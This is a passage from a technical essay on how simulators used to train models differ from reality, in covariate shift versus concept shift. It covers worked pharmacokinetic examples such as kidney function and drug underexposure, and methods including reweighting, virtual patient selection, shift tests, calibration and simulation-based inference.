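The designer of a simulator, unlike a hospital, can create more patients of the kind that is lacking. Instead of weighting the old virtual patients, the designer can draw new ones from the real distribution of inputs. In the kidney example, this means simulating 1,000 patients, 700 of them with reduced function. All of them have equal weight, so the effective sample size is 1,000 instead of 390.

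The most direct way to match simulated inputs to real ones is to run the equations on the recorded inputs of each real patient, several times if the outcome is partly random. This preserves every correlation between the inputs, including ones the designer doesn't know about. If a hospital can share only averages and ranges, the designer has to get the correlations from somewhere else. If there are very few real patients, it also makes sense to vary their characteristics slightly so that the model doesn't learn from the same people repeatedly.

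Generating new virtual patients also avoids the problem of fading weights. A developer can train a neural network on new patients at every step, so the network has no repeated patients to memorise and the developer doesn't need weights.

Weighting is still useful when new cases are hard to produce. Some simulators take a long time to run, and some developers have only a published set of virtual patients, not the program that generated it. Doctors had to choose a treatment for each of Watson's cases, so reweighting the existing cases would have taken much less work than inventing new ones, though it could not have added kinds of patients that were missing from the existing cases.

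Drawing new patients can introduce errors that are harder to notice than those from weighting. Outside the simulator's support, the weights become enormous or undefined, but a simulator will usually return an answer for any input. If the designer of the daptomycin simulator lowered the minimum age from 18 to 11, the equations would produce an AUC for every child. If the equations came from studies of adults, those AUCs might be wrong, and the covariate shift would have become concept shift. The range of patients used to derive the equations is therefore as important as the range of virtual patients.

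### Selecting virtual patients to match trials

Quantitative systems pharmacology uses large sets of equations to simulate how a disease and its treatment interact in the body. A virtual patient in this field is one set of values for the equations' parameters, such as the growth rate of a tumour. Researchers cannot measure most of these parameters in real people, so they can't take those values from hospital records.

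A widely used solution comes from a 2016 paper by Allen, Rieger and Musante. *Mathematical modeling of antihypertensive therapy* describes how researchers first create hundreds of thousands of "plausible patients" by choosing parameters within biologically reasonable limits and adjusting them until the simulated measurements are reasonable too. From these patients, they then select a virtual population whose measurements have the same distribution as those of real people.

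The selection can use importance weights, each divided by the largest weight, as the probabilities of keeping patients. In the kidney example, a researcher would keep all 200 virtual patients with reduced function and a random 10.7% (0.375 / 3.5) of the 800 with normal function. That leaves about 286 patients, 70% of whom have reduced function. This is fewer than the effective sample size of 390 from weighting, but no single unusual patient can dominate the results.

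The approach is slow for complicated models. The blood-pressure model in *Mathematical modeling of antihypertensive therapy* has 57 inputs and 54 outputs, so nearly all randomly chosen patients would have at least one unreasonable value. When a type of patient is too rare, researchers can create more. *Multiscale, mechanistic model of Rheumatoid Arthritis to enable decision making* drew new parameters close to those of the few suitable patients and ended up with about 300 virtual patients.

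### When matching outcomes hides wrong equations

The arthritis researchers selected patients by both their condition before treatment and their response to three drugs. *Leveraging quantitative systems pharmacology modeling for elranatamab regimen optimization* takes a similar approach to multiple myeloma. Its researchers began with 10,000 random sets of parameters, removed those that produced unrealistic tumours before treatment, and then selected about 120 whose response to elranatamab matched the results of two trials.

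Selecting simulated patients by their responses to treatment makes sense because those responses contain information about parameters that nobody can measure directly, such as a tumour's sensitivity to a drug. But if the model's equations are wrong, this method can select the wrong patients, whose parameters compensate for the error in the equations.

Suppose both shifts are present in the kidney example, so that 43% of real patients are underexposed. The simulator gives 50% for normal function and 10% for reduced function. A researcher who knew only the overall rate could match it exactly by choosing a virtual population in which 17.5% have reduced function:

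0.825 × 50% + 0.175 × 10% = 43%

In reality, 70% of patients have reduced function and 40% of them are underexposed. The virtual population fits the trial perfectly even though its patients don't match the real ones and its equations are wrong.

The error would appear when someone used the simulator to test a new treatment. Suppose a change in dosing halves underexposure in patients with normal function and makes no difference to the others. The simulator would predict that the overall rate falls to 22%, but the true rate would be 35.5%.

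A researcher who also had data on the patients' kidney function could avoid this by matching only the inputs and using the outcomes to test the simulator. If 70% of the virtual patients had reduced function, the simulator would predict 22% underexposure for the original treatment. Since the trial found 43%, the researcher would know that something other than kidney function was wrong.

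## Detecting a difference in outcomes for the same inputs

The trial in the last example revealed the simulator's error because the trial data included measured outcomes. At first, a hospital often has only inputs, such as age, weight and kidney function, because nobody has measured drug exposure yet. Those records cannot show whether the simulator predicts the right outcomes, no matter how many the hospital has.

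### Why real inputs are not enough

Suppose 70% of a hospital's patients have reduced kidney function. In world A, 10% of these patients are underexposed, as the simulator predicts. In world B, 40% are. A test that uses only inputs cannot tell the two worlds apart:

1. P(X) is the same in both worlds, so any set of patient records is equally likely in both.
2. The result of the test depends only on those records and on the simulator, which is also the same in both.
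3. The test therefore raises an alarm equally often in both worlds.
4. If it raises a false alarm 5% of the time in world A, it detects the error only 5% of the time in world B.

Raising alarms at random 5% of the time would work just as well. More records don't help, because the first step holds for any number of them. The true rate in world B could also be 90% or any other value, so the inputs alone don't limit how large the error can be. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) similarly argue in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that, without some assumption about the shift, an estimate of a model's accuracy on unlabelled data can be arbitrarily wrong.

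### What extra assumptions allow

Chen, Zaharia and Zou propose an assumption called sparse joint shift. It allows the outcome and a few inputs to change together. The remaining inputs must keep the same distribution among patients who have the same outcome and the same values of those few inputs.

Suppose the hospital also records whether a patient still has a fever on the third day. Among patients with reduced kidney function, fever persists in 80% of those who are underexposed and 20% of the others, in the simulator and in reality alike. If u is the share who are underexposed, then

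share with fever = 0.8u + 0.2(1 − u)

In the simulator, u is 10%, so 26% of patients have a fever. If the hospital's records show that 44% of its patients have a fever, u must be 40% there. The hospital can detect this concept shift from those records, without measuring drug concentrations.

But this answer depends on the assumption being correct. If other infections prolonged the fever in 30% of adequately exposed real patients instead of 20%, and the simulator's value of 10% for u were right, 35% of real patients would have a fever. The formula would then wrongly give 25% for u, and the mistake could not be detected from the fever records alone.

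Fever also has to be more common with one outcome than the other, or it carries no information about u. Chen, Zaharia and Zou prove a general version of this condition for cases where developers don't know which inputs changed. That condition fails if more than half the inputs may have changed. On real datasets with natural shifts, their method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

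One could also assume that a small covariate shift implies a small concept shift. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 social science studies in which 65 sites tested 25 hypotheses. Differences in participants' recorded characteristics, such as age and education, did not fully explain why results varied between sites. However, on a standardised scale, the unexplained shift was often smaller than the shift in those characteristics.

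The paper limits this finding to studies that try to follow the same design but differ in many small, unintended ways. It probably doesn't apply to simulators, because one wrong equation can cause a large concept shift even if the virtual patients' characteristics perfectly match those of real patients.

### Testing the equations on labelled patients

Once a hospital has measured some outcomes, the most direct test is to run the simulator many times on each patient's inputs and compare the results with that patient's real outcome. Suppose a developer simulates 19 AUCs for each patient, including measurement error. If the equations are right, the real AUC is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 values, so it has a 5% chance of being the lowest. If it is the lowest for 5 of 20 patients, the equations are probably wrong, because 5 or more would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.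 Covariate shift can't cause a false alarm, since every comparison uses a patient's own inputs.

Detecting concept shift is harder for a developer who has only a published set of virtual patients and cannot run the simulator. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves a limit on tests with numerical inputs such as weight. If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every possible pair of populations with the same P(Y|X), it detects any given concept shift at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size.

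No two patients have exactly the same inputs, so any difference in outcomes between the virtual and real patients could come from a single relationship in which outcomes change sharply with small changes in inputs. Developers can detect concept shift if they assume, for instance, that outcomes change smoothly with inputs, so that patients weighing 70 kg and 71 kg are comparable.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests checking whether P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each outcome group, has changed. This check can distinguish concept shift from label shift, but not from covariate shift. In the kidney example with covariate shift alone, the share of underexposed patients who have reduced kidney function rises from 5% to 32%, even though the simulator's equations are right.

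### How many labelled patients a test needs

The labelled sample from the deployment population can be much smaller than the training set, as *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) points out. In the kidney example, a hospital could measure exposure in 13 patients with reduced function and reject the simulator's 10% rate of underexposure if at least four are underexposed. The hospital would reject it 3.4% of the time if the true rate were 10% and 83% of the time if it were 40%. With 18 patients and a threshold of five, the chance of detecting a true rate of 40% rises to 91%.

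Since 70% of the hospital's patients have reduced function, it would need to test about 19 consecutive patients to find 13 with reduced function. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a smaller error, the hospital would need roughly 80 patients with reduced function if the true rate were 20%, and roughly 270 if it were 15%.

These numbers apply to one group of patients that the hospital chose in advance. If it searched through many groups for the worst one, it would need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which would require more patients.

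*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) presents a test that is meant to extract more information from a few labelled cases by combining them with many unlabelled ones. It was the strongest of the tests compared in simulations of concept shift. Those simulations kept P(X) fixed, so they do not show how well the test works when covariate shift is also present.

### Estimating the difference with two classifiers

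A test shows whether outcomes differ, but developers also need to know for which patients and by how much. Two classifiers can estimate this. One learns to tell real patients from virtual ones using both inputs and outcomes, and the other does so using inputs alone. Because P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x),

log [P_real(y|x) / P_sim(y|x)] = log [P_real(x, y) / P_sim(x, y)] − log [P_real(x) / P_sim(x)]

With equal numbers of real and virtual patients, the first term on the right is the log-odds from the classifier that uses outcomes, and the second is the log-odds from the other classifier. The table shows what perfect classifiers would learn from 1,000 real and 1,000 virtual patients in the kidney example with both shifts.

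| Kidney function and exposure | Real | Virtual | Odds of being real, given function and exposure | Odds of being real, given function | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced, underexposed | 280 | 20 | 14 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Reduced, adequate | 420 | 180 | 2.33 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Normal, underexposed | 150 | 400 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Normal, adequate | 150 | 400 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 |

For underexposed patients with reduced function, the log-odds are 2.64 and 1.25. The difference is 1.39, the logarithm of 4, and the true rate of 40% is four times the simulated 10%. For patients with normal function, the quotient is 1, so the simulated rate matches the true one. The odds of 0.375 from the classifier that uses outcomes would not show this by themselves, because they reflect only how rare these patients are in reality.

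If the hospital had only 100 labelled patients, both sets of odds would be ten times lower and their quotient would be the same. But real classifiers make errors, and errors in either classifier affect the result. With a dozen inputs and few labelled patients, the classifier that uses outcomes could memorise the real cases.

### Wrong transitions in a treatment policy

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, used two classifiers to train policies in an inaccurate simulator. As before, the state and action are the inputs and the next state is the outcome. During training, they add a correction to the reward for each step:

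Δr = log P_real(s′|s, a) − log P_sim(s′|s, a)

In the earlier example of a high antibiotic dose, 5% of simulated patients and 15% of real ones develop reduced kidney function in each cycle. The correction is log(0.85 / 0.95) = −0.11 if a virtual patient's kidneys stay healthy and log(0.15 / 0.05) = +1.10 if they don't. Although this rewards kidney damage when it occurs, the average correction in the simulator is 0.95 × (−0.11) + 0.05 × 1.10 ≈ −0.05. The average is negative whenever the simulated and real probabilities differ, so the policy learns to avoid doses whose simulated effects are inaccurate. Unfortunately, this includes doses that work better in reality than in the simulator.

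Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. In the environment that stood in for reality, the robot had a disabled joint or met an obstacle that was absent during training. On three of four tasks, the method matched or beat policies trained directly in that environment, while using one-tenth to one-fifth as much experience there. The method did considerably worse when it used only the classifier that takes outcomes into account, which can mistake a rarely visited state for a wrong transition.

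The method requires the simulator to allow every transition that is possible in reality. It also collected data by running the unfinished policy in the target environment, which would be hard to justify with patients. Hospital records could supply real transitions instead, but only for doses that doctors had given.

### Dividing up a drop in performance

If a model does worse on real patients than on virtual ones, the method of Cai and colleagues can estimate how much of the drop comes from each shift. It does this with the shared population described earlier. With equal numbers of virtual and real patients, the steps are:

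1. Train a classifier to tell real patients from virtual ones by their inputs.
2. Weight each virtual patient by the classifier's probability that a patient with those inputs is real, and each real patient by the probability that such a patient is virtual. Both weighted groups now have the inputs of the shared population.
3. Calculate the model's average error for the virtual patients, the weighted virtual patients, the weighted real patients and the real patients, in that order.
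4. Subtract each error from the next. The middle difference comes from outcomes and the other two come from inputs.

In the kidney example, virtual patients have a weight of 0.78 if their kidney function is reduced and 0.27 if it is normal. These weights produce the shared population from the earlier calculation, in which the difference in outcomes added 0.100 to the error. No weight can exceed 1, which avoids the extreme values that cause problems in ordinary importance weighting. The method needs only enough labelled real patients to evaluate a model, not to train one.

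Cai and colleagues applied it to the employment models described earlier. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost at each step.

| Shift | Inputs, training to shared population | Outcomes given inputs | Inputs, shared to deployment population |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people aged 25 or under in training | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
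| Too many people aged 25 or under in training | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The standard errors are all below 1.3 percentage points. The method attributed three-quarters of the loss in Maryland to a difference in outcomes for the same inputs, and almost none of the loss in the two age experiments. These results are a useful check on the method because Cai and colleagues created the shifts themselves and knew the right answers.

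An average can still hide a group of patients for whom a model fails badly. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* uses half of the data to search for such groups and the other half to test them. The user sets the smallest group size and the smallest performance drop that matter. If the test finds a problem, a second stage looks for one or a few variables that could explain it.

The researchers applied this method to a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. It fell by 15.4 points in a group that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. The second stage identified the number of emergency visits as the best explanation for both kinds of shift, and the researchers found that the two hospitals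 had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test no longer found a harmful covariate shift. In the dalbavancin study, the simulator and the hospital similarly used different formulas for creatinine clearance.

Finding an unknown subgroup whose outcomes differ takes far more data than testing a known one. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each population, the method detected a change in outcomes within a subgroup only 56% of the time. A standard test for differences in outcomes given inputs detected it 26% of the time.

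### How often outcomes are to blame

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the method of Cai and colleagues to census and traffic data. They found 169 pairs of places or years in which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy. Changes in outcomes given inputs explained over half the loss in 87% of these pairs, and over 60% of the loss in 70% of them. (Their introduction gives a different figure, 80%, for pairs where such changes were the main cause.)

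A model's performance dropped 16 points between New York and Bogotá taxi data, entirely because outcomes differed for the same inputs. A model of public health insurance trained on 2010 data dropped 6 points in 2017, but only 13% of that loss came from such differences.

These results describe only harmful shifts. Covariate shift may be just as common but do less damage, since a flexible model can often handle it. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025) extended the work to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and changes in outcomes were still the most common. Methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

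Liu and colleagues suspect that missing inputs cause most of the changes in outcomes. If so, simulators should be at least as vulnerable, because they usually have fewer inputs than a census and their equations can also be wrong. But neither study tested simulated data, so this evidence is indirect.

### When a wrong simulator is still useful

A simulator with concept shift may still be a better source of training data than the alternatives. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulator of a large retailer's stock. When the retailer adopts a new ordering policy, it has to forecast how many goods will arrive before it has any data on the policy's effects.

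In the first of two rollouts, real orders for individual products were typically about 70% of the simulated ones. Even so, a forecasting model trained on simulated data had an average error of 11.7% two weeks ahead, compared with 14.8% for the same model trained on real data from earlier policies. In the second rollout, the errors were 15.3% and 27.8%. The older real data had their own concept shift, because the earlier policies responded differently to the same conditions. The second rollout gives stronger evidence for the simulator, because the difference in the first is small compared with its uncertainty.

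### Inferring hidden parameters

Some researchers use a simulator to infer the hidden cause of an observation, for example a patient's clearance from a measured drug exposure. They draw values of a parameter θ from a plausible range, simulate an observation x for each value, and train a neural network to estimate θ (the label) from x (the input).

O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, define the simulation-to-reality gap for such work as

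gap = D(P_real(x), P_sim(x)), where P_sim(x) = Σ P(x|θ) P(θ), summed over the values of θ

D is a divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. (In robotics, "sim-to-real gap" often means a difference in performance instead.) A single real observation reveals little about the gap, but many can give a good estimate of it, even when the true parameters are unknown.

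A simulator can have a small gap even when its parameters are wrong. Suppose 40% of an oral drug reaches the blood, but the simulator assumes 80%. With a daily dose of 500 mg and a true clearance of 1 litre per hour, the AUC is 0.4 × 500 / 1 = 200 mg·h/L. The simulator gives the same AUC with a clearance of 2, since 0.8 × 500 / 2 is also 200. If its clearances are all twice the true ones, it reproduces every patient's AUC and the gap is zero. The error would matter if a doctor gave the patient the same dose by intravenous drip, which delivers all of the drug to the blood. The simulator would predict an AUC of 250, but the true value would be 500.

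The impossibility argument applies here too, because the gap depends only on observations. Two worlds with the same observations but different parameters have the same gap. Measuring clearance separately in a few patients, for instance after an intravenous dose, would tell them apart.

A large gap between simulated and real observations can also arise when the simulator's equations are right but its assumed range of parameters is wrong, as when it contains too few patients with low clearance. O'Callaghan and colleagues add that methods for making simulated and real observations look alike can change what θ means. Their own correction adds an explicit model of the simulator's errors, but they caution that even the best fit to the observations does not guarantee correct uncertainty ranges for θ.

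### Combining real and simulated trials

Developers may simply want to know how well a system performs in reality. A few real trials give an imprecise answer and many simulated ones may give a biased one. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine them. They run some trials both on a real robot and in simulation, under matching conditions, and many more in simulation only:

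estimated real performance = average of all simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

Suppose a robot scores 60% across all simulated trials. In the paired trials, it scores 62% in simulation and 50% in reality. The correction is −12 percentage points, so the estimated real-world score is 48%.

The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, however large the bias is. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, provided the paired trials are a random sample of the conditions of interest and the extra simulations represent the same conditions. With many simulations, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the correction, and the variance of the estimate is about

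Var(real − simulated) / number of paired trials

An estimate from real trials alone would have a variance of Var(real) / number of trials. Simulation therefore helps only if the difference between paired real and simulated results varies less than the real results do. If real and simulated results have the same variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies that pick up objects, such as toy food, and put them on a plate or in a box. Each test had 60 paired trials and a 90% confidence interval.

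| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Benefit of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials for the same precision |
| General-purpose policy, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer |
| General-purpose policy, three positions | −0.05 | None |

For the policy trained on one object, 700 extra simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two rows differ only in whether they include the position that was hardest for the robot. The simulator correctly predicted that this position was harder than the others, but it could not predict the smaller differences among the others, so more simulations would not have helped once the hardest position was excluded.

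The extra simulated objects came from a separate digital library, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real objects. If the library's objects were easier or harder to pick up than the real ones, the guarantee would not strictly hold.

A hospital could use the same method to estimate its rate of underexposure. It would measure exposure in some patients and combine the results with the simulator's predicted risk for those patients and many others whose kidney function it knows. The predicted risk is 50% for normal kidney function and 10% for reduced. If only the inputs differed, using the simulator would reduce the variance per patient from 0.172 to 0.138, so the hospital could measure about 20% fewer patients for the same precision. If outcomes for the same inputs also differed, the correlation between predicted risk and actual underexposure would be only 0.09, and using the simulator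 would raise the variance from 0.245 to 0.262. The interval would still be valid, but it would be about 3% wider than one based on the measured patients alone, so the hospital should leave the simulator out.

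## Correcting a difference in outcomes for the same inputs

Paired trials correct an average result but don't improve a model's predictions for individual patients. To improve those predictions, developers have to change the simulator, the model or how they train it. Some of these methods need no real outcomes, while others need measurements that hospitals rarely make.

### Training on many simulators

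Without real outcomes, developers cannot check whether a set of equations is right, but they can avoid relying on just one. In domain randomisation, they train a model on many simulators with different parameters or equations, as Zhang and colleagues did with nine daptomycin models.

Suppose the developer in the kidney example doesn't trust the simulator's 10% rate of underexposure for patients with reduced kidney function. The developer creates five simulators, with rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and trains a model on equal numbers of patients from each. A model whose only input is kidney function will predict the average, 30%, for these patients. If the true rate is 40%, the prediction is 10 percentage points too low, instead of 30 with the original simulator. But if the original rate was right, this introduces an error of 20 points.

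The model can be more precise if it has evidence about which simulator is closest to reality. Suppose it also receives the outcomes of ten earlier patients with reduced function, four of whom were underexposed. The best prediction is then 37%. If nine of the ten were underexposed, the best prediction would be 48%. No amount of evidence could raise it above 50%, even if the true rate were 90%, because evidence can only help the model choose among the possibilities in its training data.

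The loss of precision can make a treatment policy too cautious. Suppose a patient's drug clearance could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 litres per hour, and the AUC must not exceed 939 mg·h/L. The largest fixed daily dose that is safe in every simulator is about 282 mg. A patient with a clearance of 0.6 litres per hour would then have an AUC of about 470 mg·h/L, half the limit.

Some evidence from physics suggests that training on varied conditions makes policies more robust. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, reports that policies trained this way cope better than classical controllers when equipment develops faults or measurements are corrupted.

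The range of simulators should be based on data where possible. *Prior fitted amortized generative neural networks models for population pharmacokinetics*, a conference abstract, describes basing the range on published bioequivalence studies, which compare versions of the same drug under standard conditions. These studies usually recruit healthy volunteers, so the resulting range might not include the drug clearance of a patient in intensive care.

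### Calibrating a simulator

Once a hospital has measured some outcomes, developers can calibrate the simulator by choosing the parameter values that make its output best match those outcomes. This works well if the equations are right and only the parameter values are wrong. If the equations are wrong, the fitted values can compensate for the errors in them.

In the earlier clearance example, the simulator leaves out the liver and sets clearance to θ × creatinine clearance, but true clearance is 0.30 + 0.006 × creatinine clearance. Suppose developers fit θ to equal numbers of patients with creatinine clearances of 30 and 100. The best-fitting θ is about 0.0096, which gives clearances of 0.29 and 0.96 instead of 0.48 and 0.90. This θ is also too high as an estimate of the kidneys' contribution, which is 0.006 per unit of creatinine clearance.

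A model discrepancy term represents the error in the equations separately, so that error need not distort the estimate of θ. If developers add a constant δ to the simulated clearance and fit it together with θ, they get exactly the right values, θ = 0.006 and δ = 0.30.

This depends on having data from both kinds of patient. With data only from patients whose creatinine clearance is 100, many combinations fit equally well:

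| θ | δ | Clearance at 100 | Clearance at 30 | Clearance at 100 if another medicine blocks the liver's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Data from patients with reduced kidney function would settle the question here, but only because δ is a constant. If δ can vary with kidney function, a θ of 0.009 with a δ of 0.30 − 0.003 × creatinine clearance also gives the right total for every patient. The two versions make the same predictions until something changes only one route of elimination, as in the last column. Researchers could tell them apart by measuring how much of the drug leaves in the urine, which would give the kidneys' share directly.

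### Calibrating for the patients who matter most

Kisamori and colleagues take a different approach, which accepts that the simulator is wrong and fits it best where people will use it. They choose the parameters that minimise

Σ w(x) × (real outcome − simulated outcome)²

where w(x) is the importance weight. Their method only has to run the simulator, so it also works for programs too complicated to write as a formula.

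In their factory example, they generated the data artificially, so they knew the true average times. Average assembly time rose from 2 for small orders to 3.5 for large ones, and average inspection time rose from 5 to 7. With 50 observations, ordinary calibration gave parameters close to the small-order values, while weighted calibration gave parameters close to the large-order values. The method has no discrepancy term, so the factory would have to recalibrate if it went back to small orders.

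Weighting can help much less when one wrong equation is fitted to two groups. Suppose 80% of the patients with measured clearance have a creatinine clearance of 100 and 20% have one of 30, but 70% of the deployment population is in the lower group. For the lower group, ordinary calibration predicts a clearance of 0.27 and weighted calibration predicts 0.31, while the true value is 0.48. For the higher group, weighting worsens the prediction from 0.92 to 1.02, while the true value is 0.90. Overall, weighting lowers the average squared error by about 14%, whereas a constant discrepancy term would eliminate it.

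### Learning what the simulator gets wrong

If nobody knows how to repair the simulator's equations, a model can learn a correction from real outcomes. Developers may add a separate correction to the simulator's output, or fine-tune a model by training it on simulated data and then on real data. Either way, they have to decide how much more weight to give a few real patients' data than the simulator's.

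Suppose the hospital in the kidney example measures 13 patients with reduced function and finds that five, or 38%, are underexposed. If the developer counts the simulator's 10% rate as one underexposed patient out of ten, the combined estimate is (1 + 5) / (10 + 13) = 26%. With 50 underexposed out of 130 measured patients, it would be 36%. Giving the simulator less weight would correct the error with fewer patients, but would also make the estimate depend more on chance. In a neural network, the number of fine-tuning steps and the learning rate have a similar effect.

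Sim2Real-PK applies this idea to drug concentrations. It trains a neural network on simulated data from pharmacokinetic equations, then learns a limited correction from the records of people in cancer drug trials. *From time-series deep learning to physics-constrained population pharmacokinetics* (Xu, Ruan and Jiang, 2026) reviews its results for ibrutinib and daratumumab. It reports an F50 of 39.9%, compared with 32.1% for predictions based on population averages, and an F20 of 51.1%, compared with 38.8%. In this field, F50 and F20 normally mean the share of predictions within 50% and 20% of the measured value.

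The two results cannot describe the same predictions, because any prediction within 20% of the true value is also within 50% of it. F50 is presumably for ibrutinib and F20 for daratumumab, since the review lists the drugs in that order. If so, about 60% of the corrected ibrutinib predictions were still off by more than 50%. Xu and colleagues note that these gains are the largest among the studies they reviewed but have no confidence intervals. The comparison with population averages also doesn't show whether the method beats the standard one, which updates a pharmacokinetic model with a patient's own measurements. Across the field, Xu and colleagues find only modest gains over that standard method for patients and doses like those in the training data.

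### Keeping the equations in use

A flexible correction can end up replacing the simulator. The simulator's equations restrict what the model can do, which often raises its error on the training data. Training may therefore produce a model that ignores the equations and relies on the neural network alone. Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* by freezing the equations, so that only the correction can change. They also use separate networks to correct the drug's effect and the processes that occur without it.

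They tested the method on propofol, an anaesthetic. The frozen equations came from a study of 24 healthy adults. A newer model, based on about 1,000 people, stood in for reality. Meir and colleagues took the age, sex, weight and height of 12,155 real hospital patients and simulated how the drug would behave in each. They trained the correction on patients aged 60 or under with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or less, then compared three ways of choosing a dose:

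| Test patients | Smallest dosing error | Largest dosing error |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training patients | Neural network alone | Equations alone |
| Over 60 or with a BMI above 30 | Equations with correction | Equations alone |
| Over 60 and with a BMI above 30 | Equations with correction | Neural network alone |

The neural network performed best on patients like those in the training data and worst on those least like them. Although the equations were wrong, they made the corrected model more robust. However, the outcomes were simulated, and the two propofol models may resemble each other more than either resembles a real patient.

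Developers can also restrict a correction to the part of the simulator they trust least. Xu and colleagues describe a model in which a neural network learns only how a drug is absorbed, while ordinary equations cover its distribution and elimination. The model predicted drug concentrations accurately for new doses and new patients, though these were simulated too.

### Adapting to a new drug without retraining

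Fine-tuning has to be repeated for each new drug or hospital. AICMET, a neural network from the University of Potsdam, avoids this by learning during its initial training how to adapt. In *Amortized In-Context Mixed Effect Transformer Models*, Ojeda, Huisinga and colleagues (2025) trained it on hundreds of thousands of simulated concentration curves. Each simulated study had its own invented drug, dose and number of body compartments, with parameter ranges based on published models. The parameters also drifted randomly over time, so the network would learn to handle curves that don't follow the equations exactly.

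AICMET uses data from other people who took the same drug and a few early measurements from the new person to predict that person's later concentrations without further training. This is domain randomisation with evidence about which simulator applies, as in the example of ten earlier patients.

Ojeda and colleagues tested AICMET on real data from a trial in healthy volunteers, with ten people per substance and up to 15 measurements per person. For each prediction, AICMET used the person's first four measurements and the data from the other participants. It was more accurate than conventional pharmacokinetic models, fitted separately to each drug, for seven of the ten drugs compared. Its average error across the ten drugs was 0.53 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.62 for the conventional models. If these are natural logarithms, an error of 0.53 means predictions were typically wrong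 by a factor of about 1.7.

AICMET nearly halved the error for midazolam, from 0.67 to 0.37, but raised it for digoxin from 0.32 to 0.46. Another type of neural network trained on the same simulated curves had an average error of 0.91, so the simulated data alone do not explain AICMET's success.

AICMET could also predict the concentrations of eight substances that the body makes from these drugs, which the conventional models could not do without the rate at which the body produces each one. AICMET does not yet handle repeated doses or use patient characteristics such as age and kidney function. Healthy volunteers are also a much easier test than hospital patients. Ojeda and colleagues expect that adding patient characteristics may make fine-tuning necessary after all.

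### Correcting inferred parameters

Outcomes like drug exposure are not enough to correct a simulator that researchers use to infer a hidden parameter, such as clearance. In the earlier oral drug example, the simulator used 80% absorption instead of 40%, but it still reproduced every patient's AUC when clearance was set to twice its true value.

Developers can correct this difference using a small set of patients whose clearance is known. Suppose one of them has a clearance of 1 litre per hour and an AUC of 200 on the oral drug. At the same clearance, the simulator gives an AUC of 400. If developers double each real AUC before passing it to the network that infers clearance, the network gives the right answer.

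RoPE, a method by Antoine Wehenkel and colleagues, uses known cases of this kind to match real observations with simulated ones. It then estimates the parameter for each real observation by combining the estimates for its simulated matches. This assumes that a real observation contains no information about the parameter beyond what its simulated match contains. The assumption fails if researchers also want to infer how much of the drug each patient absorbs but the simulator uses the same figure for everyone, because the simulated observations then contain no information about differences in absorption. RoPE also needs a batch of new observations at once, so it is unsuitable for patients who arrive one at a time.

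*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2026) avoids both restrictions. It uses flow matching, which trains a neural network to move samples gradually from one distribution to another. One flow turns real observations into their simulated equivalents, as doubling the AUC does. A second flow adjusts the inferred parameters directly, which can correct errors that remain after the observations match. The method can also correct a wrong assumption about which parameter values are common.

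The method was tested on two artificial problems and two real devices, one of them a wind tunnel where the task was to infer a hatch's position from air pressure. With between 10 and 1,000 known cases, the method generally did better than RoPE and two other methods, and its advantage on the real devices was clearest when there were few known cases. All the methods improved with more cases.

One alternative was to fine-tune the original network on the known cases. With 10 or 50 cases, the fine-tuned network often gave a narrow range of parameter values that missed the true one. Ruhlmann and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to summarise only simulated observations and summarised real ones poorly. A network trained on known cases alone failed on two of the four problems even with 1,000 cases, so the simulator was useful despite its errors.

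### Using text instead of known parameters

Researchers often don't know the true parameters, which is usually why they need to infer them. *MA-SBI* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses written descriptions of the conditions, such as the instructions given to people in an experiment or public health bulletins during an epidemic. A small network turns the text into a correction, which the method subtracts from the observation before inferring the parameters.

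They compared it with RoPE on five artificial problems. The table shows how much of the error caused by the wrong simulator each method removed. A score of 100% means the method did as well as one that knows the right correction.

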